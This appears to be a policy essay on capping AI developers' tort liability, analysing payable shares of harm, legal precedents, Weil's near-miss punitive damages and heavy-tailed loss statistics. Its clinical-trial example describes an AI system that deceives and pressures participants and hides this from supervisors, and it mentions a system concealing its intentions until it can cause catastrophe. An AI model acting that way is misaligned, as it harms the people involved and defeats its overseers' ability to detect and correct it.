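These amounts can't be used to predict how large an AI disaster would be. An AI system might fail in a way that no oil well or power line could, or cause many moderate losses that never appear in a list of disasters. The size of the largest recorded disaster also depends on how long records have been kept, and a worse one may not have happened yet. The list is most useful for checking whether a proposed cap is in the range of harms that companies have already caused.

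## How much of a harm becomes a liability that must be paid

Few companies pay for as much of the harm they cause as BP did after the Deepwater Horizon spill. Some victims never find out who harmed them, courts reject many claims, and people with good claims often settle for less than they lost. The payable share, *s*, is the fraction of the harm that the company still owes after these reductions. The lower *s* is, the larger a disaster must be before a cap makes a difference.

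### What victims have to prove

A victim must show that the developer caused the injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a criminal used AI to steal a bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. Other companies may also have customized the model or built it into a product, and each can blame the others.

US courts generally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Under that test, a developer can escape liability even if its model makes disasters more common. If a model raises the yearly chance of a certain attack from 2% to 3%, it accounts for a third of such attacks, so the chance that it caused any particular one is only one in three. Unless plaintiffs can show from records that the attackers needed the model's help, the developer might owe nothing for any of the attacks.

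Under negligence, but not strict liability, victims also have to prove fault. Weil argued in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably not be liable if someone got around its safeguards and ran a huge scam, even if its engineers had known the safeguards might fail. Courts usually ask narrow questions about care. After a car accident, for example, they ask whether the driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people.

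When a criminal misuses a product, courts usually excuse the manufacturer if it could not have foreseen the misuse. AI companies have publicly warned about several kinds of misuse, so they would struggle to argue that they could not have foreseen those. But some courts have protected gun makers even from suits over foreseeable crimes. In 2005, Congress also barred most suits against gun makers and dealers over crimes that others commit with their products. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ on AI too, so a developer could owe a great deal in one state and nothing in another.

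### Losses the law leaves out

People who lose money but suffer no injury or property damage usually cannot sue a stranger for negligence. After a gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, thousands of residents moved out and local businesses lost customers. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the businesses could not recover their lost income from the gas company. If an AI system helped someone attack a power grid, a factory could probably claim for ruined machinery, but a shop that only had to close might get nothing. A legislature can change this rule, as Congress did for oil spills, which is partly why BP paid so much.

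Judges also sometimes limit liability because it would otherwise be enormous. New York courts found the utility Con Edison grossly negligent over the city's 1977 blackout. But in 1985 the state's highest court rejected a claim by a tenant who had fallen on unlit stairs in his apartment building. The tenant had no contract with Con Edison for lighting that part of the building, and the court wanted to keep the utility's liability within manageable limits.

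Customers may have signed away most of their claims, as CrowdStrike's customers did. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use capped its liability to a user at $100 or the user's payments over the previous year, whichever was greater. Courts don't always enforce such terms, particularly when a product injures a consumer.

Damages for a death are usually far below the value that regulators place on preventing one. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, the host put the regulators' figure at about $10 million. Weil replied that tort awards tend to be lower, largely because they leave out what life was worth to the person who died. D'Antoni and Tabbach (2013) point out in *Inadequate Compensation and Multiple Equilibria* that the money goes to the victim's dependents and heirs. The federal fund for families of people killed on September 11, 2001, paid an average of about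 $2.1 million per death, after deducting life insurance and similar benefits. If an AI accident killed 10,000 people, the harm from those deaths would be $100 billion at the regulators' value, but awards of $2 million each would total only $20 billion.

### Victims who never claim or who settle for less

Many people with good claims never make them. Harvard researchers estimated that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries in New York hospitals in 1984 led to a malpractice claim. The Federal Trade Commission found in 2019 that in the median consumer class action settlement that required people to file a claim, 9% of those eligible did. The share of total losses claimed is probably higher than the share of people who claim, because banks, insurers and badly injured people have more reason to sue than someone who lost $50.

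Most claims that people bring end in a settlement. Suppose a victim lost $1 million and has a 60% chance of winning, and a trial would cost each side $100,000. The victim can expect $500,000 from a trial, and the company can expect to lose $700,000, so both gain by settling for an amount in between. A victim who urgently needs money may accept even less. The settlement already reflects the victim's chance of losing, so multiplying it by 60% again would make the estimate of *s* too low.

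Victims in other countries may also struggle to collect from a US developer. US courts can refuse to hear their case if another country's courts are better placed to hear it, and if they win at home, the developer may have no assets there. Americans harmed by a foreign developer could face the same difficulty. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, suggested treaties under which countries would enforce one another's judgments.

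### Bhopal

On the night of December 2, 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Union Carbide, a US company, owned 50.9% of the subsidiary that ran the plant. Victims sued in New York, but in 1986 a judge sent the case to India, partly because the witnesses and evidence were there. The Indian government, which had taken over the victims' claims, sued for about $3.3 billion. In 1989 it settled for $470 million, or 14% of the amount it had sought.

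The Supreme Court of India's *Union of India v Union Carbide Corporation* (2023) explains why the court had approved so small a sum. Survivors needed money urgently, and a trial and appeals could have taken many years. The subsidiary's assets in India were worth only about 1 billion rupees, or $63 million at the time. To collect more than that, India would have had to ask a US court to enforce an Indian judgment, and that court might have refused because India's liability rule was stricter than the American one.

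The Bhopal settlement assumed about 3,000 deaths and 50,000 minor injuries, and the court's original breakdown left roughly $15,000 for each expected death. Officials later counted 5,295 deaths and about 528,000 minor injuries. By October 2022 the official number of victims was 573,485, according to Chemistry World's *Indian supreme court ruling effectively ends Bhopal compensation claims from Dow*, so the settlement came to about $820 per victim before interest.

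The government asked for more in 2010, and the Supreme Court refused in 2023. The court found that the fund had been sufficient, because interest and a stronger dollar had let officials pay out more than 30 billion rupees, and 500 million were still unspent. This is good evidence that the fund covered the awards officials made, but those awards could have been much smaller than the harm.

The share of the Bhopal harm that Union Carbide paid for depends heavily on how one values a life. The settlement was worth about $1.2 billion in 2025 dollars. At $10 million per death, the deaths alone cost $53 billion, and the company paid about 2% of that. Regulators use lower values where incomes are lower, so an Indian figure would have been much smaller. But even at $500,000 per death, the settlement covered less than half the cost of the deaths and none of the cost of the injuries.

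Union Carbide paid on time and survived until Dow bought it in 2001, so inability to pay is not a good explanation for the small sum. If an AI developer caused a disaster abroad and owed only 2% of the harm, a $16 billion cap would not reduce what it owed unless the harm exceeded $800 billion.

### What asbestos victims received

Asbestos can cause disease decades after someone breathes it in, so companies faced claims long after they had sold it. Johns-Manville, which had about 30% of the US market, went bankrupt in 1982. Six years later, its reorganization plan set up a trust with about $2.2 billion to pay victims.

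The plan's drafters expected 83,000 to 100,000 claims and thought the trust could pay them all in full. More than 100,000 arrived within a year, and by September 2005 the total had passed 690,000. *Recent Developments in Assessing Future Asbestos Claims Under the FAIR Act* (Lederer 2005), testimony by the trust's chief financial officer, describes how the trust cut its payments from 100% of a claim's value to 10%, and then to 5% in 2001. From 2002, the trust valued a claim for mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills within two years of diagnosis, at $350,000. At 5%, it paid the victim $17,500. The percentage later rose to 7.5%, but by 2025 it had fallen to 5.1%, according to Drugwatch.

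Other trusts also paid only part of what they considered claims to be worth. Eight trusts paid between 7.5% and 35%, according to figures from the Pennsylvania General Assembly (2013). A mesothelioma victim who qualified for all eight would have received about $155,000 on claims worth $1,185,000, or 13%. The Celotex Asbestos Settlement Trust cut its percentage from 8% to 7% in 2023, according to its *Notice of Payment Percentage and DCP Adjustments* (2023).

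These percentages would be a poor estimate of *s* because they mainly reflect how little money the trusts had for each claim. That shortage should be counted in *A*, so also using 5% as *s* would count it twice. Victims could also collect from companies that were still solvent. RAND's *Links Between Asbestos Bankruptcy Trusts, Tort Cases Examined* (2011) found that some victims might receive more in total than if every asbestos company had stayed solvent.

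The trusts' payments are also a poor measure of what the companies' owners lost. GAO's *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011) reports that asbestos trusts had paid about $17.5 billion on 3.3 million claims by 2010, or roughly $5,300 per claim. It also lists about 100 companies that went bankrupt at least partly because of asbestos.

Manville shows that early forecasts of liability can be far too low. In 1983 an expert predicted 45,000 claims by 2009, but cautioned that there could be more than 600,000 if people with only slight changes on their x-rays also filed, and many of them did. An AI system that caused slow or hidden injuries could likewise leave its developer owing many times the first estimate.

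### Payments that exceed victims' losses

Punitive damages, fines and government lawsuits can raise the payable share, sometimes above 100%. But the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that the Constitution would rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, a jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages, which the Court cut to about $500 million, equal to the compensation.

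Some statutes set damages without measuring the loss. Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 per book in its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, far more than a copy would have cost, because US copyright law lets courts award up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement.

Governments can also recover money where individual victims might struggle to prove their case. In October 2026 the pharmacy chain CVS agreed to pay $315 million to end a Justice Department lawsuit over opioid prescriptions, according to PBS News' *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case* (2026). If a cap excludes such payments, the calculation of where the cap starts to matter should leave them out of *s* and add them to the owners' losses afterwards.

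### How the payable share moves the range a cap affects

Suppose someone uses a model to attack a power grid, causing $100 billion of harm.

| Loss | Harm | Damages the law allows |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 deaths | $20 billion | $4 billion |
| Damaged property | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| Sales lost by businesses with no damaged property | $40 billion | Nothing |
| Total | $100 billion | $44 billion |

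If victims claim 90% of the allowed damages and settle for 60 cents on the dollar, the developer pays about $24 billion, so *s* is 24%. Strict liability would strengthen the victims' cases. If they could then settle for 90 cents on the dollar, *s* would rise to about 36%. A law that also let businesses claim their lost sales would raise it to 68%.

A cap of *K* starts to reduce what a developer pays when the harm exceeds *K*/*s*, where *s* is the payable share of the harm. The reduction stops growing when the harm reaches *A*/*s*, where *A* is the most the developer is able to pay. With a 40% payable share, a $16 billion cap and $200 billion of ability to pay, the reduction starts at $40 billion of harm and stops growing at $500 billion. The table shows how these thresholds change.

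| Payable share | Cap starts to matter at | Ability to pay runs out at | Cap's saving on a $100 billion harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $160 billion | $2 trillion | None |
| 40% | $40 billion | $500 billion | $24 billion |
| 100% | $16 billion | $200 billion | $84 billion |
| 200% | $8 billion | $100 billion | $184 billion |

So a reform that made it easier to sue developers would also make an existing cap matter more. At a 10% payable share, the developer would owe $10 billion for this accident with or without the cap. If a legislature raised the share to 100%, the developer would owe $100 billion without the cap and $16 billion with it.

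The table assumes that the developer always owes the same fraction of the harm. That is reasonable when the developer owes less than the full harm because deaths are undervalued, business losses are excluded or small claims are never brought. Disputes about causation, fault or criminal misuse are more likely to end with the developer owing either everything or nothing. If the developer has a 40% chance of owing the full harm, instead of always owing 40% of it, the cap starts to matter at $16 billion of harm instead of $40 billion.

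### Harms too large for any lawsuit

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that for the largest disasters, how much of the harm becomes a liability does not matter, because no court could make the developer pay. Nobody could sue after human extinction, or after a catastrophe that stopped the courts from working. An accident that killed a million people would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Weil holds that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible.

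Weil proposes making developers pay for these risks after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Victims of those accidents would receive ordinary compensation, plus punitive damages based on the catastrophe the developer had risked.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial, deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. Suppose a jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

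The aim, according to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. In the clinical trial example, $2 billion achieves that only if a near miss is certain. If using the system had just a 10% chance of leading to a near miss, the award would have to be $20 billion. In general, if only near misses lead to payment, the punitive damages for each one should be

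harm from the catastrophe ÷ number of near misses per catastrophe

Weil accepts that the remedy fails if near misses are too rare. Weil put the most that insurance would pay at about $10 billion. With 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the remedy could cover harms up to 1,000 times that amount, or about $10 trillion. With only ten, it could cover about $100 billion. A very capable system that hid its intentions until it could do enormous damage might give no warning.

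### Objections to punitive damages for near misses

Current law is a serious obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which Weil concedes would be hard to prove in most AI cases. State courts or legislatures could drop that requirement, but constitutional limits on the size of punitive damages would still apply. In the clinical trial, the punitive damages would be 200 times the compensation. If courts allowed only nine times the compensation, the developer would pay $90 million in punitive damages, less than 5% of what Weil's calculation requires.

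Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, also doubted that anyone could reliably identify which small accidents point to larger risks. Courts' estimates of those risks would vary widely, and developers might find it safer to spend on lawyers than on safety. D'Antoni and Tabbach quote the Supreme Court's Justice Stevens, who thought juries did not normally attempt such "deterrence calibration".

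Weil replied that regulators also have to estimate catastrophic risks, and before seeing how a system fails. Juries could hear from experts on both sides, and their estimates would not need to be precise as long as they weren't consistently too high or too low. This fairly answers the complaint that awards would be erratic, at least for a developer that can afford a few very large ones. But a jury's estimate of an extinction risk could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, and there may be too few cases for the errors to cancel out.

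Developers might also learn to prevent embarrassing small accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Weil acknowledged this danger in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, and would therefore award the most damages when preventing the small accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. That would help, but juries would have to estimate another difficult quantity.

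Trout proposed instead that developers pay the government a fee in advance for each large training run, based on a survey of experts about the risk of a disaster. To encourage honesty, the survey would reward experts whose answers turned out to be more common than the respondents had predicted. Developers would pay even if no near miss happened, and a cap on damages would not reduce the fee. But *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation can leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits. Trout's scheme would avoid that only if the fees matched the risks.

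### What a cap would do to Weil's remedy

A cap that applied to punitive damages could undo much of Weil's remedy. The table shows what a developer would pay after each near miss for having risked a $1 trillion catastrophe, if courts allowed awards this large. It excludes ordinary compensation and any payment after the catastrophe itself.

| Near misses per catastrophe | Punitive damages without a cap | With a $16 billion cap | Share of the catastrophic risk the developer still pays for |
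|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
| 100 | $10 billion | $10 billion | 100% |
| 50 | $20 billion | $16 billion | 80% |
| 10 | $100 billion | $16 billion | 16% |

The cap weakens deterrence most where near misses are rare, because each award then has to be very large. An annual cap could also weaken deterrence where near misses are common. If a developer had 20 near misses in one year, with an award of $1 billion for each, a $16 billion annual cap would mean it paid nothing for the last four.

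Under current law, the cap would usually make little difference to punitive damages, because constitutional limits already keep them small. It would matter more if courts accepted Weil's argument that near misses justify much larger awards. A legislature that wanted to keep that possibility open could exclude punitive damages from the cap.

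## Estimating the share of expected liability a cap removes

A developer deciding how much to spend on safety does not know whether an accident would leave it owing $1 billion or $1 trillion. A $16 billion cap would not reduce the first liability but would cut the second by $984 billion. The cap's effect on the developer's incentives therefore depends on how likely very large liabilities are compared with smaller ones.

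### Heavy tails and the tail index

Disaster losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, extreme events make up much of the total, and a single disaster can cost more than all the others combined. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) presents a database of 174 nuclear accidents since 1946, in which Fukushima alone accounted for nearly 60% of the total damage.

The simplest model of such losses is the Pareto distribution. Every loss is at least some minimum size, *m*, and the probability that a loss exceeds *x* is

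(*m*/*x*)^*a*

The number *a* is the tail index, which describes how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. A lower index means a heavier tail. Losses above $10 billion are about 32 times rarer than losses above $1 billion if the index is 1.5, ten times rarer if it is 1, and only about five times rarer if it is 0.7.

### Expected payment up to a limit

Suppose a developer's payable liabilities follow a Pareto distribution, and it never pays more than a limit, *L*. It pays the first *m* dollars in every accident. It pays each later dollar only if the liability is large enough to reach it, and the probability of reaching dollar *x* is (*m*/*x*)^*a*. Adding up these probabilities from *m* to *L* gives the average payment per accident:

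expected payment up to *L* = *m* + *m*/(*a* − 1) × [1 − (*m*/*L*)^(*a* − 1)]

If *a* is exactly 1, this formula would divide by zero, and the answer is instead

*m* × (1 + ln(*L*/*m*))

Without a cap, the limit is the developer's ability to pay, *A*. A lower cap reduces the limit to *K*, so

share removed = (expected payment up to *A* − expected payment up to *K*) ÷ expected payment up to *A*

The table gives the results for accidents that each create a liability of at least $1 billion, a developer that can pay $200 billion, and a $16 billion cap.

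| Tail index | Expected payment without the cap | Expected payment with the cap | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $2.9 billion | $2.5 billion | 12.5% |
| 1 | $6.3 billion | $3.8 billion | 40% |
| 0.7 | $14.0 billion | $5.3 billion | 62% |

The share doesn't depend on how often accidents happen. Insurers often model a year's losses as a random number of events, each of random size, and *Dark Speculation* (2025) discusses applying this model to frontier AI. In this model, doubling the expected number of accidents doubles the developer's expected payments both with and without the cap, so the share stays the same. This is useful because the probability of an AI catastrophe is hard to estimate. The amount of money does depend on that probability. If the chance of an accident this large were 1% a year, the cap would save the developer an average of $3.6 million a year with an index of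 1.5, and $87 million with an index of 0.7.

The choice of *m* also matters, especially when the tail is lighter. If the calculation included all liabilities above $100 million, the cap would remove only 4% of the expected payment with a tail index of 1.5, but still 57% with an index of 0.7.

Liabilities have the same tail index as harms if the payable share is the same for harms of every size. If the payable share falls as harms grow, liabilities have a lighter tail, and the cap removes a smaller share of expected liability.

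### Why the tail index matters so much

This table divides the liability from an accident into layers and shows how much each layer adds to the expected payment of a firm that can pay in full.

| Layer of liability | Index 1.5 | Index 1 | Index 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $1 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $1.4 billion | $2.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
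| $10 billion to $100 billion | $0.4 billion | $2.3 billion | $6.6 billion |
| $100 billion to $1 trillion | $0.1 billion | $2.3 billion | $13.2 billion |

After the first $1 billion, each layer is ten times as wide as the one before. With a tail index of 1, an accident is also ten times less likely to reach each successive layer, so every layer adds the same amount to the developer's expected payment. With an index of 1.5, the higher layers add very little, so a cap that removes them barely reduces the expected payment. With an index of 0.7, each layer adds twice as much as the one below, so most of the expected payment comes from the layers near the limit of what the developer can pay, which a cap removes first.

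If the index is 1 or less, the layers never shrink, so the expected harm is infinite unless something limits the size of a disaster. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, acknowledged that the world's money is finite, but pointed out that infinite-mean models often fit the records of large losses better than the alternatives. In practice, an infinite average is a sign that the true average depends mostly on the worst possible event, which may never have happened. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette put the average yearly damage from nuclear accidents at about $1.5 billion if no accident could be worse than Fukushima, and $5.5 billion if one could be ten times worse.

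A developer's expected payment stays finite because the developer cannot pay more than *A*. The St. Petersburg paradox shows the same effect. A casino tosses a coin until it lands tails, and pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The expected winnings are infinite, yet few people would pay even $20 to play. If the casino had only about $1 million, the expected winnings would be just $21.

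The share of expected liability that a cap removes therefore depends on the developer's wealth. If the developer could pay $1 trillion instead of $200 billion, the $16 billion cap would remove 15% of its expected payment with an index of 1.5, 52% with an index of 1, and 78% with an index of 0.7.

These percentages are shares of what the developer would have paid without the cap, not of the harm to society. Suppose the index is 0.7, the largest possible harm is $20 trillion (about the cost of COVID-19 to the United States), and the developer owes all the harm it causes. A developer with $200 billion would expect to pay 22% of the harm without a cap and 8% with the $16 billion cap. Its limited wealth would weaken its incentives far more than the cap would, but the cap would still remove most of the incentive that remained.

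### Tail indices for cyber incidents

To estimate a tail index, researchers usually choose a threshold and look only at losses above it. They divide each loss by the threshold, take the natural logarithm and average the results. The index is 1 divided by that average.

Published estimates of the tail index *a* need careful reading, because some papers report 1/*a* and others report *a* + 1. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) reports an exponent of 1.74, which corresponds to a tail index of 0.74. Using 1.74 in the formula would imply that the $16 billion cap removes 6% of the expected payment, but the correct figure is 59%.

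Henderson and colleagues used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for cyber incidents that hit several organizations at once. They found more than 150 incidents, linked to over 5,000 claims, and measured each by its number of victims because they could not determine the full economic loss from the claims. Four of the incidents were already known to have cost around $1 billion or more, and all four were among the ten largest by number of victims.

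They then estimated that an incident 100 times the size of the MOVEit data theft, which they valued at up to $200 billion, would happen about once every 206 years on average. But when they repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the data, the estimates had a standard deviation of 621 years. Two distributions with lighter tails also fitted the data slightly better than the power law, though not by enough to rule it out.

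Earlier research measured data breaches by the number of personal records lost. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, estimated a tail index of 0.7 ± 0.1. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, found that the index had fallen from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, which means the tail was getting heavier. They also found a maximum breach size, then about 200 million records, which they expected to grow by half within five years. Other researchers have disputed that the tail got heavier.

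The cost of a breach may not rise in proportion to the number of records lost. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) cites an analysis of breaches of up to 100,000 records in which cost rose with the number of records to the power of 0.76, so a breach of ten times as many records cost less than six times as much. If the same relationship held for larger breaches, an index of 0.7 for records would become about 0.92 for dollars, and the share of expected liability removed by the $16 billion cap would fall from 62% to 46%.

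Studies of financial losses disagree about whether the index is below 1. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found indices below 1 across business sectors for losses between 2008 and 2020. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) estimated about 1.24 from cybercrime complaints, 87% of which concerned fraud. Ordinary fraud is a poor comparison for an AI accident that hits thousands of companies at once, so the lower estimates are probably more relevant.

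### Nuclear accidents and pandemics

Nuclear accidents are a better comparison in one respect, because researchers have estimated their full cost in dollars. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette included property damage, cleanup, lost production and $6 million per death. For the 59 accidents after 1980 that cost at least $20 million, they estimated an index of about 0.55. They found some evidence that the very largest accidents were bigger than this distribution predicts, perhaps because an accident can get out of control once it passes a certain point.

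*A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) used a similar set of 216 nuclear incidents and got indices between 0.40 and 0.78, depending on the threshold. The estimate did not stabilize, but the index was very likely below 1.

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compared the accident record with engineers' safety analyses, which work out how a plant could fail and how much damage each failure would do. The analyses implied an index above 2, but the actual losses implied 1 or less. The $16 billion cap would remove 3% of the expected payment if the index were 2, and 72% if it were 0.55. Estimates of AI catastrophes, such as Righetti's for bioterrorism, also start from imagined scenarios, so they too could imply an index that is too high.

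In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) collected data on 72 epidemics since 429 BC that had each killed more than 1,000 people. From the roughly one-third that killed more than 200,000, they estimated a tail index of about 0.62. Going two standard errors either way gives a range from about 0.38, at which the $16 billion cap would remove 80% of the expected payment, to about 1.7, at which it would remove 7%.

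Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalyzed the same data and got an index of 0.34, but found that a lognormal distribution, which has a finite average, fitted equally well. Corral also showed that the records are very incomplete, since the only epidemic they list between 735 and 1485 is the Black Death.

Corral's disagreement with Cirillo and Taleb matters less for estimating the share a cap removes than for estimating the average death toll. That share depends only on the distribution up to *A*, and Corral's two curves were very close over the range of recorded deaths. The curves differ mainly for the most extreme events, which a developer could not pay for.

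Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used four centuries of records to measure each epidemic's deaths relative to its length and the size of the population. Their index was 0.71.

The last column of this table shows the share of expected liability that the $16 billion cap would remove if AI liabilities had the same tail index, with *m* = $1 billion and *A* = $200 billion as before.

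| Events | Source | Measured by | Tail index | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data breaches | Maillart and Sornette | Records | 0.7 | 62% |
| Data breaches, 2007 to 2015 | Wheatley and colleagues | Records | 0.57 falling to 0.37 | 70% rising to 81% |
| Cyber incidents with several victims | Henderson and colleagues | Victims | 0.74 | 59% |
| Cybercrime complaints | *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* | Money | 1.24 | 24% |
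| Nuclear accidents after 1980 | Wheatley and colleagues | Money | 0.55 | 72% |
| Nuclear accidents | *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* | Money | 0.40 to 0.78 | 79% to 56% |
| Epidemics since 429 BC | Cirillo and Taleb | Deaths | 0.62 | 67% |
| Epidemics since 429 BC | Corral | Deaths | 0.34 | 82% |
| Epidemics since 1600 | Marani and colleagues | Intensity | 0.71 | 61% |

Some kinds of catastrophe have a higher index. Chen and Wang's review lists indices of 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses and 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' losses from errors, fraud and system failures.

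### How little this reveals about AI

There is no comparable estimate for AI. The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates the severity of reported incidents on an ordered scale. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), which analyzed about 1,500 of these incidents, notes that the gaps between levels need not be equal. Estimating a tail index requires the actual sizes of losses, because the index depends on how many times larger one loss is than another. According to MIT's *incident view*, a language model assigns the ratings and the reports are voluntary, so the sample may be unrepresentative.

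*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the worst AI incidents are becoming more costly, even though incidents have become much rarer relative to AI use. In 2022, a typical news story was about an airline's chatbot inventing a refund policy. By 2025, families were suing AI companies over deaths. The paper warns that losses "could become heavy-tailed" if developers and insurers do little to control the largest risks.

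The largest loss tends to grow as incidents become more common, even if the tail index stays the same. With an index of 0.7, four times as many incidents would typically make the largest one about seven times as costly. Growth in the largest loss is therefore a good reason to worry about bigger losses, but only weak evidence that the tail is getting heavier.

There are also theoretical reasons to expect a heavy tail. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, showed how sudden jumps in an AI system's behavior could produce heavy-tailed harms. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) points out that when a widely used model fails, every company relying on it can suffer a loss at once. Three companies' models account for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. These arguments make an index well above 2 less plausible, but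 they don't establish whether the index is 0.7 or 1.5.

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) proposes using distributions from better-understood risks. This is reasonable when there is no direct evidence, but the choice of comparison largely determines the estimate. AI also changes faster than nuclear power or infectious disease, so even a good estimate might soon be out of date.

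Direct evidence on the tail index would take a long time to accumulate. The standard error of an estimated tail index is roughly the index divided by the square root of the number of events, so reliably distinguishing an index of 1 from one of 0.7 would require about 45 AI disasters costing at least $1 billion each.

With fewer events, a single disaster can change the estimate substantially. Suppose ten AI accidents above $1 billion gave an index of 1, so that the $16 billion cap appeared to remove 40% of the expected payment. One more accident, costing $1 trillion, would lower the index to 0.65 and raise the share to 65%. Anyone relying on the first estimate would have thought the cap weakened deterrence much less than the second estimate implies.

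The estimates from other fields are most useful for testing the assumption that losses above a cap are too rare to matter. That assumption could hold for AI, but AI would then differ from nuclear power, epidemics and most of the cyber incidents that researchers have studied. A careful assessment would try several values of the tail index, perhaps from 0.5 to 1.5, to see whether the conclusion about the cap changes.

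### Which safeguards lose the most value

Under strict liability, if a safeguard makes accidents of every size rarer by the same proportion, a cap reduces the developer's incentive to adopt it by the same percentage as it reduces expected liability. For example, a safeguard that halves the number of accidents of every size also halves the expected payment, with or without the cap. If the cap reduces that payment by 40%, the safeguard saves the developer 40% less.

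The table shows how much of a safeguard's financial value to the developer disappears when the $16 billion cap applies. The loss is much larger for safeguards that mainly prevent the largest accidents.

| What the safeguard prevents | Index 1.5 | Index 1 | Index 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only liabilities below $16 billion | None | None | None |
| The same proportion of liabilities of every size | 12.5% | 40% | 62% |
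| Only liabilities above $16 billion | 59% | 72% | 79% |
| Only liabilities above $200 billion | 92% | 92% | 92% |

The last row doesn't depend on the index because each accident it covers would cost the developer $200 billion without the cap and $16 billion with it. As in the earlier containment example, a system that only kept liabilities from exceeding $16 billion would become worthless to the developer under the cap.

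A cap can therefore weaken deterrence substantially even when the tail is lighter. With an index of 1.5, the cap removes only an eighth of the developer's expected payment, but more than half of its incentive to buy safeguards that work only against liabilities above $16 billion. Those safeguards matter most if the reason for regulating frontier AI is to prevent catastrophes.

The fraction of the incentive lost also differs from the increase in accidents. Under the earlier formula for care, halving the developer's expected loss from an accident doubles the chance of one. Under that formula, the $16 billion cap would make accidents 14% more common if the index is 1.5, 67% more common if it is 1, and more than two and a half times as common if it is 0.7.

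These results also bear on Trout's argument that, for heavy-tailed risks, raising a cap far above $200 billion would make developers only slightly more careful. For a developer that could pay $1 trillion, a $200 billion cap would remove 3% of its expected payment if the tail index is 1.5, but 42% if it is 0.7. A heavier tail puts more of the developer's expected payment above the cap, so a heavy tail by itself weakens the case for such a cap.

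## Worked assessments of three limits for three kinds of developer

Three hypothetical developers show how the four steps of an assessment work together. A large technology group can lose $2 trillion to a judgment, a little over half of what Microsoft was worth in November 2026. A small developer, about the size of Arcee, can lose $2 billion. A listed AI company, modeled loosely on Anthropic, has $200 billion in liquid assets and would be worth $1 trillion after an accident, so it appears in the tables twice, once for each figure.

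The $200 billion is plausible for a company like Anthropic, which had spent very little of the $141 billion it raised before its listing, according to Mowshowitz.

Each developer could cause $5 billion, $50 billion, $500 billion or $5 trillion of harm. It is strictly liable, always owes half the harm, and has no insurance. This is what its owners would lose if no law limited its liability:

| Developer | $5 billion harm | $50 billion harm | $500 billion harm | $5 trillion harm |
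|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large group (*A* = $2 trillion) | $2.5 billion | $25 billion | $250 billion | $2 trillion |
| Listed company (*A* = $1 trillion) | $2.5 billion | $25 billion | $250 billion | $1 trillion |
| Listed company (*A* = $200 billion) | $2.5 billion | $25 billion | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| Small developer (*A* = $2 billion) | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |

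The first limit is a $16 billion cap, which is close to the total under US nuclear law, but here one developer would pay all of it. The second is a $200 billion cap, the figure Trout used as an example. The third is a threshold shield that ends liability for any harm above $1 billion, without the conditions in the Illinois bill. The next table shows how much each limit reduces the owners' loss.

| Limit | Developer | $5 billion harm | $50 billion harm | $500 billion harm | $5 trillion harm |
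|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $16 billion cap | Large group | None | $9 billion | $234 billion | $1,984 billion |
| | Listed company (*A* = $1 trillion) | None | $9 billion | $234 billion | $984 billion |
| | Listed company (*A* = $200 billion) | None | $9 billion | $184 billion | $184 billion |
| | Small developer | None | None | None | None |
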